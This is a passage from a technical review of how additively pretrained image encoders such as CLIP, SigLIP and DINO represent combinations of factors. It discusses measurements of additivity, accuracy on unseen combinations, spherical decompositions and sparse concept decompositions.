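| four other styles, and sketches of classes not among the answers | 36.9% |
| four other styles, and sketches of all classes | 44.3% |

More styles helped considerably, but adding sketches of some of the test classes slightly reduced accuracy on the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with those particular classes. When they instead used sketches of classes outside the test, such an association could not favour any of the possible answers, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. The digit classifiers could take a similar shortcut by treating redness as evidence against a 6.

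Ordinary classifiers trained on the same kinds of data also improved with more styles, but CLIP was consistently better. The benefit of variety therefore seems to carry over from classifiers to CLIP, but the exact accuracies and phase boundaries probably don't.

Kempf and colleagues, who didn't measure additivity, found that their models recognised 50.7% of very rough line drawings if the class had appeared in that style during training, and only 1.7% if it hadn't. Removing the names of styles from the captions brought the embeddings of these drawings closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on classes not seen in that style was still only 0.7%. The earlier layers continued to process the drawings differently, which suggests that bringing the final embeddings of two styles closer together isn't enough for a model that learned a class in one style to recognise it in the other.

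## Measurements on pretrained encoders: how additive they are and whether that predicts generalisation

In the controlled experiments, the researchers chose which combinations to leave out, but encoders such as CLIP learn from web images, where nobody chose which combinations would be missing. Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how additive the image embeddings of 28 pretrained encoders are, and whether the more additive encoders do better on unseen combinations.

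The encoders range from 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They include OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, which apply CLIP's method to other data, and SigLIP, which is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. The survey also covers three generations of DINO, which is trained on images without captions.

| Dataset | Factors, with the number of values | Combinations |
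|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | background 64, animal 68, size 3, texture 3 | 39,168 |
| dSprites | colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal axis 10, vertical axis 10 | 64,800 |

### Projection and whitening

Uselis and colleagues change the embeddings in two ways before computing R². They first fit linear probes for all the factors and project the embeddings onto the span of the probes' weight vectors. There is one weight vector per factor value, so at most 49 of the several hundred dimensions remain for dSprites, 40 for MPI3D and 138 for PUG-Animal.

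Their reason is that a large encoder may represent much besides the labelled factors. However, these datasets have only one picture per combination, so almost all the differences between embeddings come from the labelled factors, either through single-factor vectors or through interaction terms. The projection therefore mostly removes interaction terms in directions that the probes don't use, which should raise R². Leaving these terms out is reasonable because they don't affect the probes' predictions, but the result describes only the part of the embedding that linear classifiers use.

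The next step, whitening, rescales the projected embeddings so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction. If D dimensions remain, R² becomes a simple average,

R² = (R₁² + … + R_D²) / D,

where Rⱼ² is the share of the variance along direction j that the sums reproduce. In the earlier worked example with cars and bikes, the sums reproduced 90% of the variance in the first coordinate and all of it in the second. The first coordinate varied more, so R² was 0.93. With whitening, both coordinates count equally and R² is 0.95.

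The effect is much larger when one factor dominates. In the constructed example whose embeddings contained no information about the second factor, whitening lowered R² from 0.991 to 0.564, because the whitened score is an average over one direction that fitted almost perfectly and one that held only noise.

Whitening also has the drawback of giving directions in which the embeddings hardly vary as much weight as those in which they vary a lot. If an encoder is almost perfectly additive in the stronger half of its directions but not additive at all in the weaker half, its whitened R² will be about 0.5. A value of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that sums miss half of the variation in the original embeddings.

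### Partial additivity

Across three datasets, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained encoders and between 0.12 and 0.42 for the random baseline, an OpenCLIP network with untrained weights. Every pretrained encoder was above the baseline on each dataset. The pretrained encoders differed little from one another.

If the 180,000 dSprites embeddings were random vectors, the sums would explain well under 1% of their variance. The untrained network's baseline is much higher because its output still depends on the pixels, and moving or recolouring a simple shape changes the pixels in a regular way. Some of the additivity in pretrained encoders probably has the same source.

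In the controlled experiments, R² rose above 0.8 when networks had seen most of a grid. That measurement used neither projection nor whitening, and the grids had only two labelled factors, so the lower values here don't show that pretrained encoders are less additive than those networks.

For one CLIP and one SigLIP 2 model, Uselis and colleagues also found that the variance the sums don't explain is spread over many directions, and concluded that it has no simple structure. But whitening makes this spread almost inevitable. It sets the total variance in each direction to 1, so the unexplained variance in any direction can't exceed 1. If R² is 0.5, for example, the unexplained variance must occupy at least half of the directions.

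### Predicting embeddings that the fit has not used

The survey computes R² from a fit to every combination, with none held out, which makes little difference on grids this large. For dSprites, the fit has 44 free vectors for 180,000 embeddings, so no single embedding affects it much. Predicting an embedding from a fit to all the others would give nearly the same error.

For small collections the difference can be large. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* applied the leave-one-out procedure described earlier to text and graph embeddings:

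- The sentence data came from 2,458 lines of dialogue, such as a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema. The labels were 47 concepts such as "location" and "genre", which occurred in 90 different combinations. The researchers averaged the embeddings for each combination.
- The graph data came from film ratings by about 6,000 people. Averaging over two genders and seven age groups gave 14 embeddings.
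- The word data were word2vec vectors for 278 words, labelled with 45 roots and suffixes.

The 14 groups of film viewers form a complete 2×7 grid. By the formula given earlier, the prediction for a missing group is off by 14/6 (about 2.3) times the length of its interaction term. To test whether the predictions were better than chance, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the items and repeated the procedure.

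They found that additive structure grew stronger during training. It also grew stronger through the layers of SBERT, a sentence encoder, before declining at the last one. CLIP's embeddings come from the end of its networks, so if CLIP behaves similarly, its most additive representations may be in slightly earlier layers.

The researchers also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of attributes and of embedding coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. The survey's measure, whitened R², is the average of the squared canonical correlations over the embedding's dimensions. For the film viewers, these correlations were about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the data as after five.

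### Directions and dimensions of the factors

The necessity theorem predicts cross-factor orthogonality as well as additivity. To test this, Uselis and colleagues averaged the absolute cosines between ideal words in the original embeddings, without projection or whitening. Across factors, the average was 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained encoders (about 84 degrees) and 0.32 in the untrained one (71 degrees). The pretrained encoders are thus much closer to orthogonal, although unrelated random directions in 768 dimensions would be closer still, with an average of about 0.03.

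Within a factor, the average was 0.53 to 0.55. The contrast with the values across factors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors of a factor sum to zero. If a factor has two values, its vectors are exact opposites and the absolute cosine is always 1. For three evenly spread values it is 0.5, and five of the 17 factors in the table have only three values. With 80 nouns and 80 adjectives from another dataset, a CLIP model averaged 0.10 among nouns, 0.14 among adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives. The comparison with the untrained encoder is better evidence, and the gap was even wider on this dataset, where the untrained encoder averaged 0.49 between nouns and adjectives.

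The ideal words of many factors also lie in few dimensions. For ordered factors such as size, one or two directions usually account for 95% of the variance among the values. The six sizes in dSprites lie almost on a line, and the orientations form a smooth curve in a plane. Some ordered factors need more directions, such as the vertical axis in MPI3D, whose ten values need four. Categories such as animals also tend to need more. On PUG-Animal, the variance was spread over the directions almost identically in CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

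Uselis and colleagues connect this with their result on dimensions, since an encoder that represents very many factors has few dimensions for each. For size and position, a simpler explanation is that the values have a natural order and neighbouring values look alike. Either way, such factors don't meet the span condition of the 2025 proposition, though linear classifiers can still separate their values.

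### Additivity and accuracy on unseen combinations

In the survey's main test, Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on a random 10% of the combinations. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² tended to be more accurate on held-out combinations. The untrained encoder scored low on both measures. Uselis and colleagues present these results in scatter plots with one point per encoder. In the accompanying text, they call the association consistent but don't give a correlation coefficient.

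The held-out combinations are only partly new to the probes. In dSprites, any two values of different factors, such as a colour and a position, occur together in at least 1,800 combinations. The probes train on a random 10% of combinations, which includes at least about 180 examples of every pair, so a held-out combination is new only as a full set of six values. MPI3D is similar. PUG-Animal is a harder test because each animal appears against each background in only nine combinations. All nine are missing from the training data with probability 0.9⁹, so about 39% of these pairs are new to the probes.

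Uselis and colleagues repeated the test with training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, using three random selections for each. The association remained positive throughout. In a separate set of splits, it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum, especially on dSprites and MPI3D. Results at very small shares are hard to interpret for PUG-Animal, because 0.1% of its combinations is only 39 pictures. At least 29 of the 68 animals are then missing from the training data, and additive structure can't help a probe identify an animal without any examples of it.

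A more serious problem is that R² and accuracy depend on the same probes. If a factor is hard to read from an embedding, its probe will have low accuracy and its weight vectors will point in noisy directions, which lowers the projected R². Even with perfect probes, the two measures overlap. In the simplest case, with one direction and a factor with two values, the share of variance along the direction that the label explains is the squared correlation between the label and the embedding's position along that direction. The same number determines how well a linear fit can predict the label from that position.

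The overlap isn't complete, since the counterexamples to the theorem's converse had perfect probes but an R² as low as 0.32. Uselis and colleagues also found that R² rose with the amount of data used to train the probes, levelled off, and then jumped when they were trained on nearly all of it. The ranking of the encoders stayed the same, so the choice of training split doesn't explain the association, though how easily the factors can be read still might.

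General model quality could also explain the association. A better encoder may represent every factor more clearly and so have both a higher R² and a higher accuracy, even if additivity has no effect on accuracy. The untrained baseline shows that size and architecture alone aren't enough to do well, but it can't separate additivity from quality, because an untrained network lacks both. The 28 encoders also aren't independent, since many differ from another in the set only in size or image resolution.

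A stricter test would compare encoders whose probes are equally accurate on the combinations they were trained on, and check whether the more additive encoders lose less accuracy on new combinations, as the theory predicts. Overall accuracy depends on both this loss and how clearly the encoder represents each factor.

### Factor vectors from two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues (2025) avoided trained probes by classifying with the factor vectors themselves. They solved for these vectors using only two combinations per value, the number in their proposition, and then labelled images of the remaining combinations by projecting their embeddings onto the vectors.

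The encoders tested were CLIP, DINOv2 and two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other with the first version of DINO. None was perfect, but all four exceeded 90% accuracy on the background in PUG-Animal. In every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% on at least one factor.

CLIP was strongest on colour, including the colour of digits and of objects in Shapes3D. DINOv2 was strongest on shape, size, orientation and animal identity. Captions often name colours, which may explain CLIP's advantage, while DINO's training encourages similar embeddings for differently coloured versions of the same picture. An encoder's average R² can mask large differences between factors, much as average accuracy did in the controlled experiments.

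This test is harder than fitting probes on 10% of a six-factor grid, because whole pairs of values are missing and the classifier can use only what the additive model provides. Low accuracy is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the factor's effect changes from one combination to another, or that the effect is constant but small compared with other differences between the pictures.

Uselis and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the same encoders, choosing the best of a linear classifier and two small neural networks. The pretrained encoders did better on unseen combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they all improved as the probe saw more combinations. If the embeddings had been fully additive and the probes had exploited this, the gains would have stopped after a few combinations per value.

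### Combinations that the encoder has probably not seen

All the tests so far leave open whether the encoder saw the combinations during its own training. Abbasi and colleagues filtered their generated adjective-noun pictures to avoid this problem. They made about 420,000 pictures with the image generator SDXL Turbo and kept about 60,000 in the final dataset, ImageNet-AO (short for "attribute-object"). These cover 22,426 adjective-noun pairs, about 35% of the possible pairs of 96 adjectives and 663 nouns. The dataset includes only pairs that the generator managed to draw, so it may leave out the hardest combinations.

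The encoder had to pick the right caption from all the remaining pairs, so guessing would almost never succeed. The best model, a large variant of CLIP called EVA02-E-14-plus, was right 69.7% of the time. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a CLIP model with a large transformer as its image encoder, reached 50.3%, and a smaller model trained on 15 million pictures from the YFCC collection reached 11.5%. CLIP models can recognise many combinations that are, or very probably are, unseen in the strict sense.

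These results also bear on the role of general quality. Models with more training data usually did better on both ImageNet and ImageNet-AO, but the two accuracies can come apart:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-AO |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION | 75.3% | 63.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, 384-pixel images | 78.5% | 63.0% |
| SigLIP SO400M, 384-pixel images | 83.1% | 63.0% |
| ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, 378-pixel images | 84.4% | 64.2% |

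ImageNet accuracy rises by nine points in this table while accuracy on new combinations barely changes. Ordinary object recognition therefore isn't enough to predict how well a good encoder handles unusual pairs. The table doesn't show that general quality is irrelevant, because all four models are among the thirty best on ImageNet-AO, and selecting models this way weakens any relationship. The choice of training data also matters. A ViT-L/14 reached 54.7% when trained on an unfiltered web collection, and 62.6% when trained only on the images in that collection that an existing CLIP model rated as well matched to their captions.

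In 2026, Uselis and colleagues repeated their comparison on ImageNet-AO, using captions as classifiers. They kept the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, which left 3,243 pictures covering at most about half of the possible adjective-noun combinations. Because some combinations were missing, they found the factor vectors by least squares. The captions were "A picture of [noun]" and "A picture showing [adjective]". They did the same with PUG-Animal, whose factor values are also easy to put into words.

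Encoders with a higher R² were again more accurate on both datasets. On ImageNet-AO, the untrained encoder had an R² below 0.1, close to the 0.05 that random vectors would give on a grid of this size. These results are the best evidence so far that the association extends to combinations the encoder hasn't seen. The measures still overlap, because the caption vectors now determine both the projection and the accuracy.

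The link between additivity and correct classification is much weaker for individual pictures. Uselis and colleagues looked at the ImageNet-AO pictures that a SigLIP 2 model represented most and least additively. Sums reproduced more than 75% of the variation in the first group and less than 10% in the second, yet both groups contained correct and incorrect classifications. Some of the worst fits came from wrong labels, such as an orangutan labelled as a gorilla.

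### Disentanglement in earlier work

Before the survey, Abbasi and colleagues had already related the structure of CLIP's embeddings to accuracy on ImageNet-AO. They used three standard measures of disentanglement, treating the adjective and the noun as the factors:

- For the Z-diff score, one takes pairs of examples that share a value of one factor and averages the absolute differences in each coordinate. A classifier then has to tell from these averages which factor the pairs share.
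- The DCI disentanglement score is high if each coordinate of the embedding helps to predict only one factor.
- The explicitness score is high if a classifier can predict the factor values from the whole embedding.

More accurate models tended to have higher scores for both text and image embeddings, and the text embeddings scored higher. But none of these scores measures additivity. Rotating all the embeddings together would preserve every parallelogram and the accuracy of every linear probe, but it could change the Z-diff and DCI scores, which depend on individual coordinates. Explicitness doesn't depend on individual coordinates, but it measures how easily a classifier can read the factors, so it would probably rise with accuracy whether or not the embeddings are additive.

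Abbasi and colleagues also measured what share of the available dimensions the embeddings use appreciably, and found that more accurate models used a smaller share. This fits an additive structure, which limits the number of dimensions, but the limit is loose here. Additive embeddings for 96 adjectives and 663 nouns can span up to 1 + 95 + 662 = 758 dimensions, nearly all of the 768 in a ViT-L/14. The models that used few dimensions must have had adjective and noun vectors confined to a small part of the space, or embeddings that were compact for some other reason.

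In another test, they added the text embedding of a new adjective to the embedding of a picture and searched for the picture nearest to the sum. The result counted as correct if it showed the original object with the new adjective. Models trained on LAION and on another large collection, DataComp, did best, and these were also among the most accurate on ImageNet-AO. The test used only 200 queries per model.

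Two further experiments used Shapes3D. In the first, the researchers found the 100 most important coordinates for each factor and counted how many the factors shared. In the second, they took two pictures that differed only in the object's colour and swapped the most important colour coordinates between the embeddings, counting how many swaps it took before the model matched the picture to a caption with the new colour.

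| Training data | Image encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet-AO | Shared coordinates | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 63.5% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION | ViT-B/16 | 60.0% | 5 | 60 |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 59.4% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 50.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 47.5% | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/32 | 45.8% | 6 | 30 |
| Conceptual Captions | ResNet-50 | 25.7% | 15 | 200 |
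| YFCC | ResNet-50 | 11.5% | 21 | 250 |

Abbasi and colleagues concluded that more accurate models need fewer exchanges. This is true within the LAION models and within the OpenAI models, but not across the two groups. LAION's ViT-L/14 was 13 points more accurate than OpenAI's but needed 40 exchanges rather than 5. The weakest models also had the least training data, so general quality could account for much of the remaining trend.

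Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the additive structure comes from language. Words are discrete and recombine freely, so the text encoder learns to separate adjectives from nouns, and contrastive training then passes this separation to the image encoder. Text embeddings score higher than image embeddings, and the two scores correlate across models, which fits this account. But the 2026 survey found a similar R² in the DINO encoders, which never trained on captions, so language can't be the only source of additive structure in image embeddings.

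## Tasks in which sums replace the original embeddings

Researchers can also test an additive decomposition by replacing the original vectors with sums and checking whether a classifier or an image search still works. If the embeddings were exactly additive, the results would not change, so any gain or loss in accuracy comes from the interaction terms that the sums leave out.

### Classifying pictures with sums of caption vectors

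Trager and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind on CLIP in 2023. The model had to name both the adjective and the noun for 12,995 pictures from MIT-States, choosing among all 28,175 combinations, and both the material and the type for 2,914 shoes from UT-Zappos, choosing among 192. They compared three sets of class vectors:

- Full captions, such as "an image of a sliced apple", give one vector per combination.
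- Encoded single words come from the captions "image of a sliced object" and "image of an apple".
- Ideal words are the averages of the full captions' embeddings.

| Dataset | Class vectors | Both right | Adjective or material right | Object right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | encoded single words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
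| UT-Zappos | full captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT-Zappos | encoded single words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT-Zappos | ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, the approximation did better than the original caption embeddings, probably because most of the 28,175 captions describe things that don't exist. With so many candidates, the interaction term of some absurd caption will often match the picture by chance, and averaging each adjective over 245 nouns removes most of this noise. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It found that sums of caption vectors beat full captions on MIT-States when every combination was a candidate, but did worse when the candidates were only the combinations that occur in the dataset.

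On UT-Zappos, classification with ideal words was more accurate than with full captions for materials, but less accurate for complete combinations of material and shoe type. Many materials occur in only a few types of shoe, so the interaction terms may contain useful information about which materials and types go together.

Ideal words outperformed encoded single words in all six comparisons, because the encoded words lie far from the captions. On UT-Zappos, the average squared distance between a caption's embedding and the mean of its two encoded words was 88% of the average squared distance between two different captions. For sums of ideal words, the figure was 28%.

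These experiments show that a classifier can often work without the interaction terms. They don't test unseen combinations, because the researchers encoded a caption for every combination before averaging.

### Adding image vectors to a caption

A second experiment by Trager and colleagues used DeepFashion2, a collection of clothing photographs, to search for one particular garment in a described scene. The model gets five pictures of, say, a certain shirt, and has to find a photo of someone wearing it on a couch. The query vector is

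u("A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch") − (average image embedding of shirts) + (average image embedding of this shirt).

This assumes that the difference between this shirt and shirts in general is the same in every scene, which is the parallelogram condition again. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right picture comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. Here it is as a percentage:

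| Query | Score |
|---|---|
| caption alone | 17.6 |
| caption plus this shirt, without subtracting the average shirt | 22.1 |
| PALAVRA, which trains a new word for each garment | 28.4 |
| full sum | 37.0 |

The sum needed no training and beat the trained method by almost nine points, although the test was small, with 221 pictures of 50 garments. Most of the gain came from subtracting the average shirt embedding. This removes what the shirt shares with other shirts, which the caption already covers. It also removes an offset between CLIP's image and caption embeddings, which occupy different regions of the sphere even when the image and caption match.

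Contrastive training tolerates a constant offset between image and text embeddings, known as the modality gap. If we add the same vector g to every image embedding, the score of a caption u changes by u·g for every image, so the same image still matches it best. The best-matching caption for an image also stays the same if all captions have roughly the same inner product with g.

Trager and colleagues suggest treating modality (image or text) as another factor with its own ideal word. That vector cancels when one image embedding is subtracted from another, so the difference can be added to a caption's embedding. The method requires only that differences between image embeddings correspond to differences between caption embeddings, so matching images and captions need not lie close together.

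### An additive decomposition on the sphere

Averaging works less well for pictures than for captions. A photo of a red car may also show a driver, a road and a blue sky, and there may be no photo of a blue apple. CLIP's unit-length embeddings also lie on a sphere, but their sums generally do not. Berasi and colleagues designed the spherical decomposition, Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings (GDE), to deal with all three problems in five steps.

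1. **Find the centre.** The intrinsic mean μ is the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the surface. The algorithm starts from a point on the sphere, such as the ordinary average rescaled to length one. It maps the embeddings onto the flat space tangent to the sphere there, averages them, moves to the point on the sphere that corresponds to this average, and repeats. Three to five rounds were enough.
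2. **Flatten the sphere.** The logarithmic map turns each embedding u into an arrow in the space tangent at μ. The arrow points towards u, and its length is the angle θ between μ and u:

 Log(u) = θ · (u − (μ·u)μ) / ‖u − (μ·u)μ‖

3. **Average the pictures of each combination.** Pictures that match their own caption well get more weight. The weights are proportional to exp(s/t), where s is the cosine between picture and caption. The researchers chose t on validation data.
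4. **Average over combinations.** The vector for "leather" is the plain average of the results of step 3 over all leather combinations that have pictures.
5. **Add and return to the sphere.** To represent leather boots, one adds the vectors for "leather" and "boots" to get v, and applies the exponential map, which reverses step 2:

 Exp(v) = cos(‖v‖) μ + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

For example, let μ be (0, 0, 1), the vector for "leather" (0.3, 0, 0) and the vector for "boots" (0, 0.4, 0). Their sum has length 0.5, and the exponential map takes it to roughly (0.29, 0.38, 0.88), which has length one. This is the class vector for leather boots, and it can be computed even if the data contain no pictures of them.

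The weights in step 3 matter little. Using the same weight for every picture lowered the main score only from 13.9 to 13.6 on UT-Zappos and from 8.6 to 8.2 on MIT-States.

Step 4 is more questionable. In MIT-States, fewer than 5% of combinations have training pictures, so a plain average for an adjective also includes whatever its few nouns have in common. This explanation fits some of the failures Berasi and colleagues show when they turn sums into pictures with an image generator, where "inflated" added round objects and "boat" added water. A least-squares fit could correct this if the known combinations are well connected.

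### Results on shoes and everyday objects

The researchers computed the vectors from training pictures and classified test pictures by their inner products with the class vectors. Some test combinations were missing from the training pictures, though CLIP's own training data may have included them.

Classifiers of this kind tend to favour seen combinations. To correct for this, evaluators add a constant to the scores of all unseen combinations. Raising the constant increases accuracy on unseen combinations and lowers accuracy on seen ones. The area under the curve of unseen against seen accuracy (AUC) summarises both. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100, but one that never exceeds 30% accuracy on either kind can score at most 9. The table gives unseen accuracy at the most favourable constant, and the candidates are the combinations that occur in the dataset.

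| Class vectors | UT-Zappos, AUC | UT-Zappos, unseen | MIT-States, AUC | MIT-States, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full captions | 4.4 | 45.7% | 11.1 | 45.3% |
| caption vectors, flat sums | 4.0 | 45.7% | 8.2 | 43.0% |
| caption vectors, spherical sums | 6.4 | 48.2% | 10.0 | 45.2% |
| image vectors, flat sums | 0.9 | 32.1% | 2.0 | 20.9% |
| image vectors, spherical sums | 13.9 | 55.9% | 8.6 | 36.1% |

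On UT-Zappos, spherical sums of image vectors scored three times as high as captions. The comparison favours the sums, which draw on about 23,000 labelled photographs of shoes, while the captions use none. CLIP may also represent shoe-trade terms such as "nubuck" and "hair calf" poorly. The advantage was largest for an older CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder (8.6 against 1.5) and disappeared for SigLIP (24.7 against 24.6), whose captions work much better.

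On MIT-States, image sums did worse than captions. Berasi and colleagues point to the dataset's noisy labels and smaller number of pictures. It has about 260 per adjective and 120 per noun, compared with about 1,400 per material and 1,900 per type of shoe in the shoe dataset. When all 28,175 combinations were candidates, the two methods were about equally accurate on unseen combinations, at 8.5% for image sums and 8.3% for captions.

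The accuracies on unseen combinations matter most for this subject. The class vector for an unseen combination is computed without any pictures of it, yet classifying images with these vectors often gave the right combination in both datasets. The vectors for adjectives and nouns must therefore work, at least partly, for combinations other than those used to compute them.

Berasi and colleagues also generated pictures of 100 unseen combinations from each dataset by feeding the sums to a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts CLIP image embeddings. Measured with a CLIP model, these pictures were slightly closer to their labels than pictures generated from text, at 0.68 against 0.62 for shoes and 0.58 against 0.55 for MIT-States. This is weak evidence, because the generator was built to reproduce CLIP embeddings and the pictures were also scored with CLIP.

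### Whether flat sums fail for images

In the table, image embeddings seem to be additive on the sphere but not in flat space, and Berasi and colleagues conclude that linear structures are insufficient for images. However, their two methods may also differ in the lengths of the class vectors.

The exponential map gives every class vector length one. Berasi and colleagues describe the flat version only as their own method with the sphere replaced by flat space, and don't mention rescaling its sums. If they didn't rescale them, the flat class vectors had different lengths, because an average of unit vectors is shorter the more the vectors differ. Inner products then favour classes whose pictures all look alike. Here is a made-up example with an image of a boot at (0.8, 0.6):

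| Class | Average embedding | Length | Inner product with the image | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loafers (similar pictures) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| boots (varied pictures) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.999 |

The image points almost exactly in the direction of the boots, but the inner product assigns it to the loafers.

Centring can't explain the failure if the flat version used plain inner products, because the common mean adds the same amount to every class's score. Centring would matter only if the researchers rescaled the vectors afterwards.

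Curvature seems too weak to explain the drop in AUC from 13.9 to 0.9. Image embeddings in UT-Zappos lie on average 0.49 radians (28 degrees) from their centre. At that angle, the logarithmic map gives a vector only 4% longer than projecting the embedding straight onto the tangent space would. For MIT-States, at 45 degrees, the difference is 11%. In the leather boots example, adding the two vectors to μ in flat space and rescaling the result gives a direction only two degrees from the spherical one.

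The results don't separate the effect of curvature from that of length. To separate them, one could rescale the flat sums to length one and repeat the comparison.

*Compositionality with Primitives*, which shares an author with the original GDE study, comes close to this test. It applies the method to DINOv2, whose embeddings are not confined to a sphere, so the decomposition reduces to ordinary flat sums. It scores these sums by cosine, which removes the effect of length. On MIT-States, with all combinations as candidates, the harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen combinations was 6.6% for flat sums and 3.0% for captions. The caption score is easy to beat because DINOv2 never trained on captions and needs a separately trained link to a text encoder. Still, flat sums of image vectors clearly can work. The main comparison has no flat version for CLIP, the model over which the dispute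 began, so the question remains open for that model.

Other measurements also suggest that flat additivity in images is partial. Uselis and colleagues found R² values of 0.4 to 0.6 for flat sums on synthetic grids. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports an R² of at least 0.75 for CLIP's image embeddings of scenes, though its sums add one vector per object rather than one per factor value. Neither result is directly comparable with accuracy on web photographs, which vary in many ways that the labels don't cover.

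### Scoring the parts separately

*Compositionality with Primitives* also argues that building a vector for each combination is unnecessary. Its method maps the test image into the tangent space and adds the image's cosine with the adjective vector to its cosine with the object vector. For CLIP, this raised the harmonic mean from 9.4% to 10.9% on MIT-States and from 58.8% to 92.2% on Clothing16K, a collection of clothing pictures.

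The two procedures would be identical with plain inner products, because these can be added term by term. The improvement must therefore come mainly from how each procedure handles length. In a sum, a long object vector can outweigh a short colour vector, whereas separate cosines give both the same weight. The size of the improvement on Clothing16K shows how much the handling of length can matter even when the underlying vectors stay the same. This makes length a more plausible explanation for the failure of the flat sums.

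UT-Zappos was an exception, with 16.4% for sums and 8.0% for separate scores. The paper attributes this to the low variance of the shoe embeddings. Whitening them increased the variance and raised the result for separate scores to 13.8%. But moving all embeddings away from their centre by the same factor would leave the cosines in the tangent space unchanged, so low variance alone can't be the cause. Whitening also changes the relative importance of different directions, which probably explains the improvement.

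### Removing a misleading background

Factor vectors can also help a classifier ignore a factor. For example, a classifier trained on Waterbirds may learn to recognise the bird's usual background instead of the bird. The standard metric is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background, which tends to be one with an unusual background. The same problem occurs in CelebA with hair colour and gender.

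CLIP's captions have this bias too, perhaps because "waterbird" by itself suggests water. Trager and colleagues put sentences such as "This is a picture of a forest." and "This is a picture of a beach." in front of each bird caption and averaged the embeddings for each bird. The two averages then contain the same mixture of backgrounds, which largely cancels when the classifier compares them.

Berasi and colleagues did the same with images. They first averaged within each group and then across the two backgrounds, so the few water birds on land counted as much as the many on water. They compared this method with several others, including FairerCLIP, which was designed to remove such biases from CLIP.

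| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary captions | 44.4% | 84.3% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| averaged captions | 64.6% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| ordinary linear probe | 65.4% | 97.7% | 30.4% | 94.6% |
| FairerCLIP | 86.0% | 92.2% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| spherical image vectors | 86.4% | 91.5% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

The linear probe had the best average accuracy on both datasets but very low worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where it had evidently learned the shortcut. The image vectors needed little data. With a quarter of the training pictures, their worst-group accuracy fell by less than one point.

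These results show that averaging over one factor can largely isolate another. They don't help settle the dispute over flat sums, because the comparison has no flat version for images. All four groups have training images, so the results also involve no unseen combinations, and the classifier never adds two factor vectors.

*Compositionality with Primitives* repeated the test and got similar results for CLIP, with 85.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds. DINOv2 averaged 85.5% but reached only 48.0% on its worst group, so the method doesn't work equally well for every encoder. The paper states that it uses no group labels, but its general formula weights each picture by comparing it with a caption for its own attribute and object, which for Waterbirds would name the group.

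### Sums of words without a grid

All the methods so far need a grid of labelled factors, which most pictures don't have. SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead writes each picture's embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings of ordinary words and phrases. For a photo of a dog on a beach, the weight might be large for "dog", moderate for "sand" and small for "wave".

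For an image embedding z and a vocabulary with text embeddings c₁, …, c_K, SpLiCE looks for weights w₁, …, w_K that minimise

‖z − Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first term measures how badly the sum fits. The second penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty the method would show very little, because a vocabulary of 15,000 phrases has far more vectors than the embedding has dimensions. Some combination of positive and negative weights would probably fit any vector perfectly, even a random one.

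SpLiCE differs from a grid decomposition in more than scale. In a grid decomposition, the vectors for "red" and "car" predict where the embeddings of red cars should lie before the encoder has processed a picture of one. SpLiCE fits its weights to each picture's embedding, so it can give "red" a different weight for a red car than for a red bike. A good SpLiCE fit is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings form parallelograms.

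The modality gap is a greater obstacle here because sums of text vectors have to reproduce an image vector. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue that, because of this gap, fitting each image exactly is the wrong aim. Their method, GRACE, is designed to preserve the similarities between images instead.

GRACE measures the cosine between the picture and every phrase in its vocabulary. A small neural network then reduces the scores of phrases it classes as irrelevant, and GRACE turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the text vectors lies among the text embeddings, so GRACE applies a learned rotation to move it towards the image embeddings. Training rewards sums that lie closer to their own picture than to other pictures, and that have the same cosines with one another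 as the original embeddings. Further loss terms favour using few phrases and using similar phrases for pictures of the same category.

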